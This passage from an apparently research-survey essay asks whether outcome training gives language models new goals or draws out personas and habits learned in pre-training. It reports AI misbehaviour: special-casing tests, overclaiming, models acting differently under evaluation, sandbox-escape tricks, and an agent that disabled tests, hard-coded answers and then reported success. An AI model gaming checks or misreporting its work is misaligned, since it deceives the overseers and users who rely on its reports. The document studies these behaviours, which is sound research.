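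Hubinger and colleagues argue that a developer can condition a predictor on an observation, such as a camera showing a diamond in a vault, but not on the diamond really being there. Passing a test suite is also only an observation. Training on passes selects for whatever most often leads to a pass in the base model's text, and on hard tasks this may not be working code.

The base model matters much less when the answers earn different rewards. In the calendar task, a correct program earns 0 and one with the special line for 1900 earns 1. With the same $\beta$, training multiplies the odds of the special line over correct code by 55. Correct code would remain the more common answer only if the base model had preferred it by more than 55 to 1.

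### From answers to characters

The formula concerns answers, but we can extend it to characters if we assume that the base model first draws a character $c$ and then writes as that character. The updated probability of the character is

$$P^*(c) = \frac{1}{Z}\,P(c)\;\mathbb{E}\!\left[e^{r/\beta} \mid c\right]$$

We can model the speaker as having a 90% chance of being a careful engineer and a 10% chance of being a corner-cutter. The corner-cutter special-cases the tests in a fifth of attempts and otherwise fails. The engineer never special-cases the tests, and solves a third of easy tasks and one in ninety hard ones. These numbers reproduce the base model's rows in the table. Training on the easy task lowers the probability of the corner-cutter from 10% to about 6%, while training on the hard task raises it to 45%.

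If the character carries over to other work, training the agent on tasks too hard to solve honestly would make it cut corners when it writes a report or plans a trip, even though no grader rewarded that. But the same rewards could instead teach the agent only to special-case tests on hard coding tasks. We can't use the formula for characters to predict which will happen, because we assumed in writing it that training acts on characters.

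Marks and colleagues call the strong version of this idea "fine-tuning = conditioning". On this view, a base model has a range of hypotheses about who is writing, and each training example strengthens the hypotheses that predicted it. Marks and colleagues think the strong version is somewhat overstated. Post-trained models contain some features (patterns of internal activity that represent a concept) that their base models lack, although in one study these made up less than 1% of the total.

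### How practice departs from the optimum

Some developers leave out the penalty, as ByteDance and Tsinghua University did in DAPO, a training recipe published in 2025. Korbak and colleagues show that without the penalty, the best model puts all its probability on the highest-reward answers. If honest and special-cased answers tie for the highest reward, every mixture of the two is equally good, so the objective no longer preserves the base model's ratio between them. Korbak and colleagues also cite experiments in translation, summarisation and code generation where maximising reward alone made a model's outputs less varied and less fluent.

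The starting point still matters in that case, because training has to move the model from there to wherever it ends up. In Geodesic's simplified equations, an answer's score rises in proportion to how often the model already gives it. On the hard task, the first update for special-casing would be twice as large as the one for the honest fix, so special-casing's lead would grow beyond 2 to 1.

Training also updates the model only on answers it samples, whereas the optimum depends on every possible answer, including ones that no training run will ever sample. In a group of eight attempts at the hard task, the chance of at least one honest fix is about 8%, and the chance of at least one special-cased pass is about 15%. In 78% of groups, every attempt fails and the update is zero.

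Developers usually stop training well before the optimum. Hubinger and colleagues note that stopping early keeps the new model close to the old one, and that adding an explicit penalty for moving away often changes little. But they were writing in 2023 about training on human feedback, and developers now run outcome training for much longer. The reference model is also often one that has already been trained to imitate good answers, rather than the base model.

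Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that their Bayesian reading leaves some regularities unexplained. In one set of experiments, for example, reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence throughout training. Their formula describes only the end point of training. It is most useful for short or penalised training on tasks where the intended and unintended answers earn the same reward. A long run without a penalty, scored by a faulty grader, could lead a model to produce text far from anything its base model would have written.

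### What a training example implies about its author

The persona account's most distinctive predictions are about narrow training. Marks and colleagues suggest asking what sort of character would give the trained answer to a prompt, and expecting the Assistant to become more like that character in general.

The best-known result of this kind comes from *Emergent Misalignment*, in which Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 exchanges. In each, a user asks for code and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it. The researchers then asked the model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, including statements that AIs should rule over humans, while the original GPT-4o gave none. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct,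 an open model from Alibaba. It did not arise when the researchers trained on secure code, or on insecure code framed as educational.

The educational version is the most informative part of the experiment. The assistant still writes insecure code, but a user has asked for it, perhaps to teach a class. On the persona account, insecure code is evidence of malice when the assistant supplies it unasked, but of helpfulness when a user requests it.

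Inoculation prompting works on the same principle, since the training prompts request or permit the bad behaviour. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play rather than for actual bullying. They also report that training Claude to cheat on coding tasks made it broadly misaligned, but that explicitly asking it to cheat during training prevented this.

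Other explanations fit the same results. The fine-tuned model may have learned a rule such as "write insecure code when asked", which the ordinary questions would not trigger. The broad misalignment may come from damage to earlier safety training, as the subtitle of *Re-Emergent Misalignment* suggests, without any inference about a character.

A less alarming experiment helps to separate these explanations. After researchers trained a model to use archaic names for birds, it also gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct in the early 1880s. Safety training does not teach a model how many states there are, so damage to that training would not explain the answer. An author who uses those bird names probably lives in the nineteenth century, and the model's other answers changed to fit such an author.

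Models can also pick up behaviour from descriptions alone. In a 2023 experiment that Marks and colleagues describe, Berglund and colleagues trained a model on many paraphrases of the statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to respond as Pangolin, the model answered in German, although it had seen no example of Pangolin doing so. Hua and colleagues later trained Llama Nemotron on documents stating that it adds type hints (optional labels for the kind of value a variable holds) to its Python code only during evaluations. The model then added them when it was told, or could infer, that it was being evaluated.

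These experiments are a problem for any theory that models act only in ways that training has reinforced. No grader scored the models on answering in German or writing type hints. The models learned a fact about a character the way they learn other facts, and it changed how they played that character.

Models can also pick up traits from descriptions of humans. *Story Imprinting* (2026) fine-tuned models only on third-person stories about human characters, and the assistants absorbed traits from the characters who resembled them. Marks and colleagues report that when Tice and colleagues (2026) added more descriptions of well-behaved or badly behaved AIs to the pre-training text, the finished assistants behaved correspondingly better or worse. Developers could use this finding to improve their models, but it also means that published predictions of AI misbehaviour may contribute a little to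 that misbehaviour.

Some habits of trained assistants are hard to trace to any reward. OpenAI's o3, which had a great deal of outcome training, sometimes claims to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. A grader has no obvious reason to reward such claims, but a person in the assistant's position might well make them.

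### Persona features inside the network

If post-training selects a character that already exists, the network should represent the Assistant with features it learned from people in its training text. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal activity of networks, have looked for such features and changed them to see the effect.

Wang and colleagues (2025) compared GPT-4o before and after the kind of fine-tuning that makes it broadly misaligned. Several features had become more active, and the one they called the "toxic persona" feature controlled the misalignment most strongly. They could increase or suppress the bad behaviour by turning it up or down. In pre-training documents, the same feature responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. This is better evidence than behaviour alone because it connects the change to something the model had learned about people.

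Chen and colleagues (2025) found similar directions in the network's activity for traits such as sycophancy and a tendency to make things up. Prompts and fine-tuning both moved the model along these directions. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) examines when these directions form. Directions extracted from early snapshots of a base model still steered the same traits in the finished assistant. The paper concludes that pre-training sets the persona and that post-training only adjusts how strongly it is expressed.

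That conclusion goes further than the experiment supports. A direction that still works after post-training shows that the model kept its representation of a trait, such as sycophancy. It doesn't show that the model uses only traits from pre-training, or that the traits determine what an agent does forty steps into a repair job. Marks and colleagues also warn of a streetlight effect. Features that a model reuses from pre-training may be easier to interpret than new ones, so researchers would find more of them even if new ones mattered as much.

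### Traces of prediction in reasoning models

Further evidence comes from how well models perform tasks. *Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy et al., 2023) argued that a system trained to predict text should find a task easier when the right answer is probable as text, even if probability has nothing to do with the task. The paper tested GPT-4 on a simple cipher that shifts every letter a fixed number of places in the alphabet. The decoding procedure is the same for every message, but GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the hidden text was a probable sequence of words and only 13% when it was an improbable one.

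The same researchers repeated their tests in 2024 on OpenAI's o1, which had learned to reason at length through reinforcement learning. It did much better than earlier models, especially on unusual versions of common tasks, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word. But its accuracy still depended on how probable the text was. On shift ciphers, it ranged from a little under half on the least probable texts to over 90% on the most probable, and o1 wrote more reasoning before answering when the text was improbable.

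A predictor that is unsure how to decode a word will lean towards the word that usually fits there. For most messages this is a sensible way to combine weak evidence with prior knowledge, and it has the same form as the multiplication in the formula for $\pi^*$, but it fails when the correct answer is unusual. Forecasters can therefore expect errors to drift towards what people usually write. For example, a coding agent may "correct" an unusual but intended line into the common version. o1 is now several generations old, so the size of its bias is a poor guide to current models. A model could also keep this bias in its abilities while pursuing reward or outcomes, so we can learn little about motives from the ciphers.

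### Mistakes that no character would make

Assistants also behave unlike anyone in their training text. Models that could solve advanced mathematics problems have claimed that 9.11 is greater than 9.9 or miscounted the letters in "strawberry". When asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, Claude Haiku 4.5 confirmed the equation in its private reasoning, told the user it was incorrect, and then apologised and said it was correct.

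Marks and colleagues reply with an analogy to fiction. If a character in a story says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not have known better. The line would count against the persona account only if it served some purpose other than portraying the character. Marks and colleagues compare the model to the author, and attribute its strange mistakes to gaps in its knowledge or an inconsistent picture of the character. In the sum, for example, the model may have predicted that the Assistant would both answer "no" to trick questions and be right.

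Adversarial strings are a harder case. With access to a model's parameters, researchers can search for a sequence of apparently meaningless words and punctuation that makes it comply with a harmful request. Nothing in such a string suggests to a reader that the Assistant has become more willing to help. Marks and colleagues suggest that the string corrupts the simulation, much as getting a story's author drunk would change how a character behaves. They also explain that the search looks for strings that make the reply open with agreement, and that a model that has begun to agree will predict more agreement. But the persona account can't predict which strings will produce that opening, and anyone who relies on the Assistant's good character for security needs to know which ones will.

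A pure predictor's guesses about what users will write should also be impartial. Marks and colleagues tested this with a prompt in which a user promises the model a harmless task if a coin lands heads and a harmful one if it lands tails. The model then completed the user's sentence reporting the result. In one example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1%. Across 50 variants, it gave a higher probability to whichever result led to the task it preferred, while its base model typically put both results near 50%.

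So post-training had changed the model's predictions about someone other than the Assistant. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) looked for the origin of this bias in the training snapshots of OLMo 3. The bias appeared in the version trained to follow instructions, during training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, but it did not appear at any stage in the version trained to reason. Outcome training is therefore an unlikely source, at least in this family of models. The model may be giving the Assistant's traits to other speakers, but if so, it no longer predicts users accurately. Whether it also has agency beyond its personas is a separate question.

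The account's most serious weakness is that one can easily fit a character to a result after seeing it. Insecure code might come from a malicious programmer or from a careless beginner, who would have no wish to rule over humans. If the fine-tuned model had merely become worse at programming, one could have explained that just as well by citing the beginner. Marks and colleagues published their explanation a year after the experiment, and they acknowledge that it is often hard to tell whether a behaviour supports their view.

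Researchers could remove much of this freedom by testing the base model first. Before fine-tuning on insecure code, they could have it write many stories and dialogues in which a programmer hides a security hole, and count how often that programmer turns out to be hostile, careless or joking. The counts would give a numerical prediction of how the fine-tuned assistant should behave. For the calendar agent, they could compare two prompts, one asking for a correct calendar and one asking only for passing tests. Suppose the programmers who add the line for 1900 in the base model's text turn out to be dishonest after the first prompt and merely obedient after the second. The persona account then predicts that rewarding the line will spread dishonesty only when the prompt asks for a correct calendar.

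## The case for learned habits without a goal

Some of what trained models do seems to fit neither a character nor an aim. Outcome training may leave a model with many separate habits that each earned reward in training and now appear whenever the context triggers them, even if they no longer achieve anything. To predict such a model, we would ask which training situations a new task resembles and what the model learned to do in them.

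### How a behaviour becomes a habit

Outcome training can reinforce actions that contributed nothing to the reward, such as the calendar agent's file listing. Listing files has almost no downside for the agent, so later training does little to weaken the habit, and the agent may still list files in projects where the list is useless. This fits Turner's account, in which reward strengthens whatever led up to it. A model with many such habits would resemble Mallen's "kludges".

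Behaviours that did help to earn reward can also become habits. In a 2026 essay on the stock phrases that recent chat models overuse, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist suspects that developers had a second model judge replies across many kinds of task, and that replies containing certain phrases reliably scored well. A model could then earn reward by always writing those phrases, without working out what would score well in each case. He says he doesn't know what such judges assess, or whether a judge caused these tics at all.

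If he is right, models learn habits when the grader is easy to satisfy and something more flexible when it is demanding. Suppose one stock sentence satisfies the grader in 98% of attempts. Working out what the grader will reward each time can then raise the average reward by at most 0.02, so training barely favours the extra reasoning. But suppose a model has to escape from many different sandboxes (sealed-off computing environments), and the best single trick works in only 5% of them. Finding a new trick for each sandbox can then raise the average reward by up to 0.95.

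### Reflexes and flexible pursuit

nostalgebraist calls the fixed behaviours "reward-instilled reflexes" and contrasts them with "flexible reward-pursuit". A reflex stays the same when the model gets evidence that it no longer works. In flexible pursuit, the model adapts to such evidence, for example by trying a second exploit when the first one fails. Pursuit usually takes more reasoning, but models can reason without writing it down, so it is easier to test whether the behaviour changes.

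This suggests testing whether a behaviour is a habit by removing the reason for it, checking that the model has understood the change, and seeing whether the behaviour stops. Shah and colleagues' agent kept following its partner while its reward fell, so by this standard it had a habit.

nostalgebraist's main example is the stock phrases. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 can explain accurately why a phrase doesn't work on a particular user, and then it uses the phrase again. He thinks that overclaiming, in which a model describes its work as better or more complete than it is, is also a reflex. He finds it easy to get Claude Opus to acknowledge that he dislikes overclaiming, and nearly impossible to get it to stop. A model that wanted to satisfy the user would stop, and so would one that wanted a judge to believe the user was satisfied, because the judge could read the user's complaints.

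But a reward-seeker might also continue. As nostalgebraist notes, a judge may check only whether a reply has some feature, and ignore what the feature does to the user. If the model believed that its grader worked this way, complaints from the user would give it no reason to change. So the experiment has to remove the right reason:

| What the model learns | It aims to satisfy the user | It aims to satisfy the grader | Overclaiming is a habit |
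|---|---|---|---|
| The user dislikes overclaiming | Stops | Stops only if it thinks the grader minds too | Continues |
| The grader penalises overclaiming | Continues if it thinks the user likes it | Stops | Continues |
| Both | Stops | Stops | Continues |

Only the last row separates a habit from both aims. nostalgebraist's examples belong in the first row, while the experiment by Højmark and colleagues varies what a model believes about its grader. Even in the last row, a model might keep overclaiming because it can't tell when it is doing so, so researchers would also have to check that it can recognise overclaiming in its own reports.

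The distinction matters for predicting dangerous behaviour. nostalgebraist imagines a model trained only in sandboxes that all had the same flaw. In ordinary use, it might start every session with its escape command, which refers to a folder the user doesn't have, and try the command again later for no apparent reason. This would be annoying, but only a model that had learned to look for flaws could escape from a sandbox with a different one.

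### Why current models are useful

nostalgebraist does not think that models have only reflexes. He points out that METR, an organisation that measures the abilities of AI agents, could not give OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol a meaningful score on its long tasks because the model cheated so much. OpenAI's agents also hacked into the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, combining several methods of attack. No fixed habit could do that.

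But nostalgebraist argues that a model that sought reward unconditionally would be nearly useless. Most of the tasks users set have no answer key to steal or scoring program to exploit, so the model would waste time and money looking for them. On the remaining tasks, users would get exploits instead of work. Yet he uses Sol almost every day to write code and discuss software design, and says he has never seen it cheat. He often has to push it to delete tests that are no longer useful. The faults he sees are smaller, such as failing to mention flaws in its own work or fussing over minor errors that are easy to check.

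He suggests that models recognise "graded episodes", contexts that look like an exam, with a defined task and a score at the end. They pursue reward flexibly in these episodes and mostly do what the user means elsewhere. He compares them to people who looked for clues to the marking scheme at school but don't look for a marking scheme at work.

His own informal trials also support this view. When he gave Claude models a numerical score to raise, they fixated on it and found solutions that exploited its flaws. When he removed the score and showed them the scoring rubric as a description of the kind of thing he wanted, the results were much closer to his intentions, though perhaps slightly worse by the rubric. He presents this evidence as anecdotal and thinks someone should test the hypothesis that reward-seeking is triggered by contexts that look graded.

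The argument from usefulness works well against the idea that a model seeks only reward, but it is much weaker against the idea that a model seeks reward when it expects to be graded and otherwise acts on other motives. Such a model would be as pleasant to work with as the one nostalgebraist describes, because it would have little reason to think anyone was scoring an ordinary conversation.

### Schoen's objections

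Bronson Schoen, who worked on the contrastive-belief experiment, replied in the comments that nostalgebraist gives his own experience too much weight. Greenblatt and others report that models fairly regularly exploit tests and graders in ordinary coding. Schoen also sees growing evidence that many models adapt to what they believe the grader wants. He thinks it is no mystery why models often don't cheat, since nobody claims that they always do.

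They also disagreed about where Sol's skill at software design comes from. nostalgebraist had assumed that no grader could train this skill directly, and was struck that it had spread beyond graded tasks while the cheating had not. Schoen answered that developers probably use models both to write rubrics for such work and to grade it. If so, developers may have trained the skill directly. Another commenter added that complex rubrics and realistic prompts make it hard to guess what a grader will reward, so the easiest way to score well may be to do what a reasonable user would want. In that case, outcome training produced much of the good behaviour as well as the bad.

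nostalgebraist replied that he was already convinced that models adapt to what they believe the grader wants. He also found it plausible that many users see regular cheating, because his claim was that the behaviour depends on context. Schoen considered this claim more reasonable than the general impression the essay gave, but complained that it was hard to pin down predictions that could turn out false. He conceded that researchers' concepts and tools for studying these behaviours are still crude. nostalgebraist then ended the exchange, and they did not agree on an experiment.

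nostalgebraist and Schoen both accept that models sometimes pursue reward flexibly and sometimes don't. They disagree about whether the faults people see in everyday work are mostly reflexes. nostalgebraist says they are, because the faults persist when users object to them. That evidence covers only the first row of the table, so Schoen's reading is still possible.

It is also unclear what makes a model switch. One commenter suggested that what matters is whether the model is in a short exchange with frequent human input or a long unsupervised run. Greenblatt often runs agents unsupervised on very large tasks, and finds that cheating seems to increase with the amount of work they do. The commenter described telling an agent to keep working until a few hundred tests passed. Hours later it reported success, but it had disabled 15 tests that it called impossible and hard-coded the answers to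 10 others. The run was long and had a visible target, so either could explain the cheating. Researchers could test this by giving agents the same long task with and without a score.

### How consistent are the errors?

If small differences in context trigger different habits, a model's mistakes should vary from one attempt to the next. A model that steadily pursues one wrong goal should make more consistent mistakes. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured this consistency by having models attempt the same task at least 30 times and splitting their error into two parts:

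$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias measures how far the average attempt is from the correct result, and variance measures how much individual attempts differ from that average. The paper defines error-incoherence as the total variance across a set of tasks divided by the total error. It is 0 if every mistake is consistent and 1 if the average attempt is exactly right.

For software repair, the score is 1 if a unit test passes and 0 if it fails. If a model passes one test in a share $p$ of its attempts, the split becomes

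$$\underbrace{1-p}_{\text{error}} = \underbrace{(1-p)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

Suppose a model passes a test in 18 of 30 attempts. The error is 0.4, of which 0.16 is squared bias and 0.24 is variance, so the error-incoherence is 0.24/0.4, or 0.6. For a single test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate, so if the model improves from 18 passes to 27, its error-incoherence rises from 0.6 to 0.9. Over many tests, the measure is an average of the pass rates, weighted toward the tests the model fails most often.

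Hägele and colleagues tested models from 2025, including Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. The tasks included science and general-knowledge questions, 500 software repairs and questionnaires about safety. Error-incoherence rose as models reasoned longer or took more actions. In an extreme case, the researchers repeatedly asked Sonnet 4 the same question about being disconnected, and it switched between two answers almost every time.

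Longer reasoning might simply mean that the question was harder. To control for this, Hägele and colleagues divided the attempts at each question into a shorter half and a longer half. The two halves were about equally accurate, but errors were considerably more incoherent in the longer half. *another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* argues that a long chain of reasoning may be able to justify more of the answer choices than a short one, whichever model writes it. The result would then reflect the questions more than the models. Another reader thought the trend trivial because models make more mistakes on harder tasks, but more failures on a single test actually lower its error-incoherence.

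The results for model size are mixed. As the Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors became less incoherent on easy general-knowledge questions and more incoherent on the hardest, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. Bias fell at a similar rate on both, but variance fell more slowly on the hard questions. The researchers also trained small networks, of 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate an optimiser stepping towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As these networks grew, bias fell much faster than variance, which the researchers interpret as learning the right objective before learning to pursue it reliably.

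In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, the forum user RobertM argues that this experiment gives almost no evidence about wrong goals, because the small networks' high bias came from a lack of ability. He also notes that as Google's Gemma 3 models got larger, their incoherence on the general-knowledge questions fell in four of the five difficulty groups and rose slightly in the hardest. The "Hot Mess" paper also cites a survey in which more intelligent animals, humans, organisations and AI models were judged less coherent, but the survey relied on the impressions of only 11 raters.

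RobertM mainly objects to the measure. He imagines a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001. Its errors are almost entirely "incoherent", but he asks why that should reassure anyone that it won't pursue a harmful goal. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, the paper's senior author, replied that this would be a much better position to be in, and that he trusts measured trends in errors more than thought experiments about superintelligence. But RobertM's model is reassuring because its errors are small, and error-incoherence doesn't measure their size. A commenter pointed out that the measure can also penalise good play. The best strategy in rock-paper-scissors is to choose at random, so an expert's moves would vary from game to game.

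In a comment on RobertM's post, a member of the paper's team agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and said "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. The commenter also conceded that some of the writing had overstated the implications for superintelligence.

Variance can also have several causes. *the hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* distinguishes a model that loses track of something it read earlier, one that never looks for information it needs, and one whose values are wrong for the situation. It proposes two separate tests. Repeating the crucial information just before the decision should fix only the first problem, and prompting the model to ask for more information should fix only the second. The post predicts that lost information accounts for most of the incoherence in long runs, but it includes no test results. If the prediction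 is right, a model could have a stable goal and still fail erratically because it forgets what the goal requires.

These measurements only slightly support the habits account. They suggest that these models' errors on long tasks often don't come from steadily pursuing one wrong goal. But a habit that appears in every attempt produces bias, just as a steady wrong goal does. A model that overclaimed in all 30 reports would have an error-incoherence of 0. Averaging many answers reduces variance, as the researchers confirmed with groups of up to 32, but it would not remove such a habit.

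Hägele and colleagues also chose tasks where they believed the graders rewarded the right thing. They split bias into how far the model departs from its training objective and how far that objective departs from what developers intended, and they worry that the second part will dominate as models improve. The faulty test in the calendar task causes this second kind of bias.

### Where habits stop predicting

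Habits are most useful for predicting what a model will do in situations similar to its training. If we know that a model learned to write confident reports after coding tasks, we can expect a confident report after the next one, even when the user has asked it to state its doubts. But if the same model negotiates a contract, we can't tell from the habit account which of its coding habits the negotiation will trigger. As with Mallen's mixtures, a forecaster has to name the habit and its trigger in advance.

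A large enough collection of habits can also look like a goal. A model might write a special case for a test that seems wrong, overwrite a timer when speed determines its score, and flatter a reviewer who grades its prose. If it has a suitable habit for every grader it meets, we can predict its behaviour just as well by assuming that it does whatever the grader rewards. By the behavioural definition, it then has that motivation. One of nostalgebraist's readers compared such reflexes to those of a toad, citing Dennett's view that brains also consist of simple mechanisms. More varied training could make a model's reflexes respond to more features of its situation, until they were hard to distinguish from the pursuit of a goal. A new kind of grader would still help to tell them apart, since a model with only the old habits would have no suitable response.

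Some habits may also have begun as ways of pursuing a goal. Early in training, a model might reason that its grader gives confident reports higher scores. After thousands of rewarded reports, it could write confidently without that reasoning, much as a commuter takes the usual route without thinking. The commuter will still check a map if the road is closed, and the model may still be able to reason about its grader if the habit stops earning reward.

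A second experiment could detect this by stopping a behaviour from working while leaving the reason for it in place. If the special line for 1900 no longer made the faulty test pass, an agent with only the habit would keep adding the line, but an agent that had merely stored the result of trying to pass would look for another way to pass.

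## Does outcome training add agency or draw out what prediction learned?

A base model's training text includes work by careful engineers and by people who write code that handles only the tested cases, and the model can write like either. If outcome training only makes some of these existing behaviours more common, we can predict a trained agent mostly from what we know about text and the characters in it. But if outcome training builds new machinery for pursuing goals, that knowledge will mislead us whenever the machinery determines what the agent does, and we will predict better using the outcome-seeking and reward-seeking accounts.

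Most of the relevant experiments measure abilities, which give only indirect evidence about aims. The calendar agent could have written the special line for 1900 before any outcome training, so training could give it a new aim without teaching it anything about code. Training could also teach a model a better way to search files without changing its aims, so that it uses the new method just as the Assistant would. Still, if training adds very little overall, it is less likely to have added a new source of goals.

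### Where the goals could be

Marks and colleagues ask whether the Assistant is the only source of agency in a chat assistant, and they set out a range of answers. They use "agency" to mean, roughly, having preferences about the future, reasoning about the consequences of actions, and acting to bring about the preferred future.

The "operating system" view, at one end of the range, holds that the network is a simulation engine with no aims, like janus's simulator. On this view, post-training can change the character it simulates, or add something simple such as a filter for sexual content, without giving the engine goals. If this is right, someone who knew the Assistant's traits perfectly could predict everything the model does except the engine's mistakes.

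At the other end, the network has aims of its own and plays the Assistant because doing so serves those aims. Marks and colleagues call this the "shoggoth" view, after a tentacled alien that wears the Assistant as a mask. Knowing the Assistant's character would not be enough to predict such a system, because the network could stop playing the Assistant in a situation unlike its training. Mallen's schemer could be a network of this kind, or it could be a persona, since fiction contains many scheming AIs.

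On the "router" view, which lies in between, post-training adds a simple mechanism that chooses which persona to simulate. Suppose developers train an assistant to keep users engaged. The network might learn to try different personas, such as a funny one and then an argumentative one, until it finds one that holds the user's attention. The system as a whole would then steer towards engagement, even if none of the personas cares whether the user stays.

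A router could deceive people without any dishonest persona. Marks and colleagues imagine training a model to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to simulate a well-informed character who lies. Or it could switch to a character whose knowledge ends in 2020, and who truthfully says they don't know, whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case, researchers who searched the network for signs of lying might find none.

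Marks and colleagues expect a router to be much less sophisticated than the personas it chooses between. One could probably guess its "goal" from the training, and the router might stop working in unfamiliar situations. A forecaster who accepted this view would look at what training rewarded to predict which persona appears, then predict each reply from that persona.

Reinforcement learning can create agency without personas. Networks that started from random parameters, with no human games to copy, learned to play chess and Go better than any person. But a language model already contains machinery for simulating people who pursue many different goals. Marks and colleagues argue that training will tend to reuse this machinery, much as evolution turned the same forelimb bones into wings, flippers and hands. They think their argument could become weaker if developers train models on work that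 no human character does, such as running hundreds of factories directly from sensor readings. Their impression is that the persona account did not become worse at predicting assistants' behavior during 2025, although post-training grew substantially that year.

### Counting what a model can solve

Part of the case for the operating system view is that post-training teaches models little. Researchers test this by giving the base model and the trained model many attempts at the same problems. The measure pass@$k$ is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then

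$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a test has one easy and one hard problem. The base model solves the easy one in 20% of attempts and the hard one in 2%. Training raises the first figure to 90% and lowers the second to zero.

| | Easy problem | Hard problem | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.997 |
| Trained model | 0.90 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.50 |

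The trained model is four times as good on a single attempt, but the base model overtakes it at nine attempts. In practice nobody knows $p$, so researchers draw $n$ attempts, count the $c$ correct ones, and calculate how likely a random selection of $k$ of them is to include a correct one:

$$\text{pass@}k \approx 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\Big/\binom{n}{k}$$

For example, if 2 of 10 attempts are correct, the estimate for $k=5$ is $1 - 56/252$, or about 0.78.

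Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, found this kind of crossover in mathematics, coding and visual reasoning. In one experiment, they trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B on 2,000 maths problems and tested it on 821 others:

| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
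| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues also compared which problems each model could solve. On 30 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of about 50 coding problems, the trained model solved 20, and the starting model solved 19 of those. They conclude that the training they studied made models better at finding solutions they could already produce, but gave them no new kinds of reasoning.

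Lucky guesses could inflate pass@$k$ in mathematics, where a flawed argument can end in the right number. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school-level problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. Even after this check, whether a model "can solve" a problem depends on the number of attempts, and they acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct proof.

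### Why the range narrows

A model can learn new solutions and still have a lower pass@256 if it loses more solutions than it gains. Song, Kempe and Munos (2025), in *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, studied how these losses happen by comparing the number of training problems a model had solved so far with the number the base model solved when sampled equally often. The model in training was ahead at first but eventually fell behind.

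Song and colleagues found that outcome training made a model give fewer distinct answers than the base model, even to problems it had not solved during training. This is odd because a problem on which every attempt fails gives no update. The change carried over from the solved problems, where the model had learned to concentrate on the right answers. Adding a bonus for answers that the model had rarely tried reduced this loss of variety, and the better versions of the bonus also improved test scores.

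If training on some problems also makes a model's answers to other problems less varied, that is evidence that outcome training changes something general. But it doesn't favour either view of agency, since a simulation engine that had settled on one careful character would also give less varied answers. Lower randomness doesn't fully explain the crossover. When Yue and colleagues made a trained model's output as random as its base model's, the trained model still fell behind the base model over many attempts.

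### Longer training and a little teaching

Training on maths may fail to add abilities because the model never produces a first success to reinforce. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*. They gave a model 256 attempts at each problem to find those it could barely solve or just failed to solve. A teacher wrote out the reasoning for 20 of these problems. They trained the model to imitate that reasoning, then gave it ordinary outcome training. They repeated the cycle three times.

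Across five starting models, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 percentage points, whereas plain outcome training lowered it by 0.5 points. So reinforcement can strengthen methods that the starting model almost never used, once the model has been shown them. But the new methods came from a teacher, so the experiment doesn't show whether a model can discover them unaided.

Much longer training might produce the missing successes by chance. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 136,000 problems for about 16,000 GPU-hours. The developers penalised the model for moving away from a reference copy, but periodically replaced that copy with a more recent version so that the model could keep changing. Single-attempt scores rose by an average of 14.7% in maths, 13.9% in coding and 54.8% on logic puzzles. We cannot tell from these scores whether the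 starting model would have solved the same problems in a few hundred attempts.

The dispute is still open. Liu and colleagues reported in 2025 that prolonged training expands the set of problems a model can solve. Yang's 2026 preprint, *What Outcome RL Buys*, presents results for 20 trained models that mostly point the other way. The models had all learned to reason at length before the outcome training that Yang studied, and each had a limited number of tokens for its answer. Yang therefore divides an improvement into finishing more often, being right more often after finishing, and solving problems that the starting model finished eight times and got wrong every time.

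Suppose a starting model finishes half its answers and gets 60% of those right, for a score of 30%. After training it finishes 80% and gets 65% right, for a score of 52%. If we ignore newly solvable problems, the split is

$$\underbrace{(0.8-0.5)\times 0.65}_{\text{finishing: }0.195} + \underbrace{0.5\times(0.65-0.6)}_{\text{reliability: }0.025} = 0.22$$

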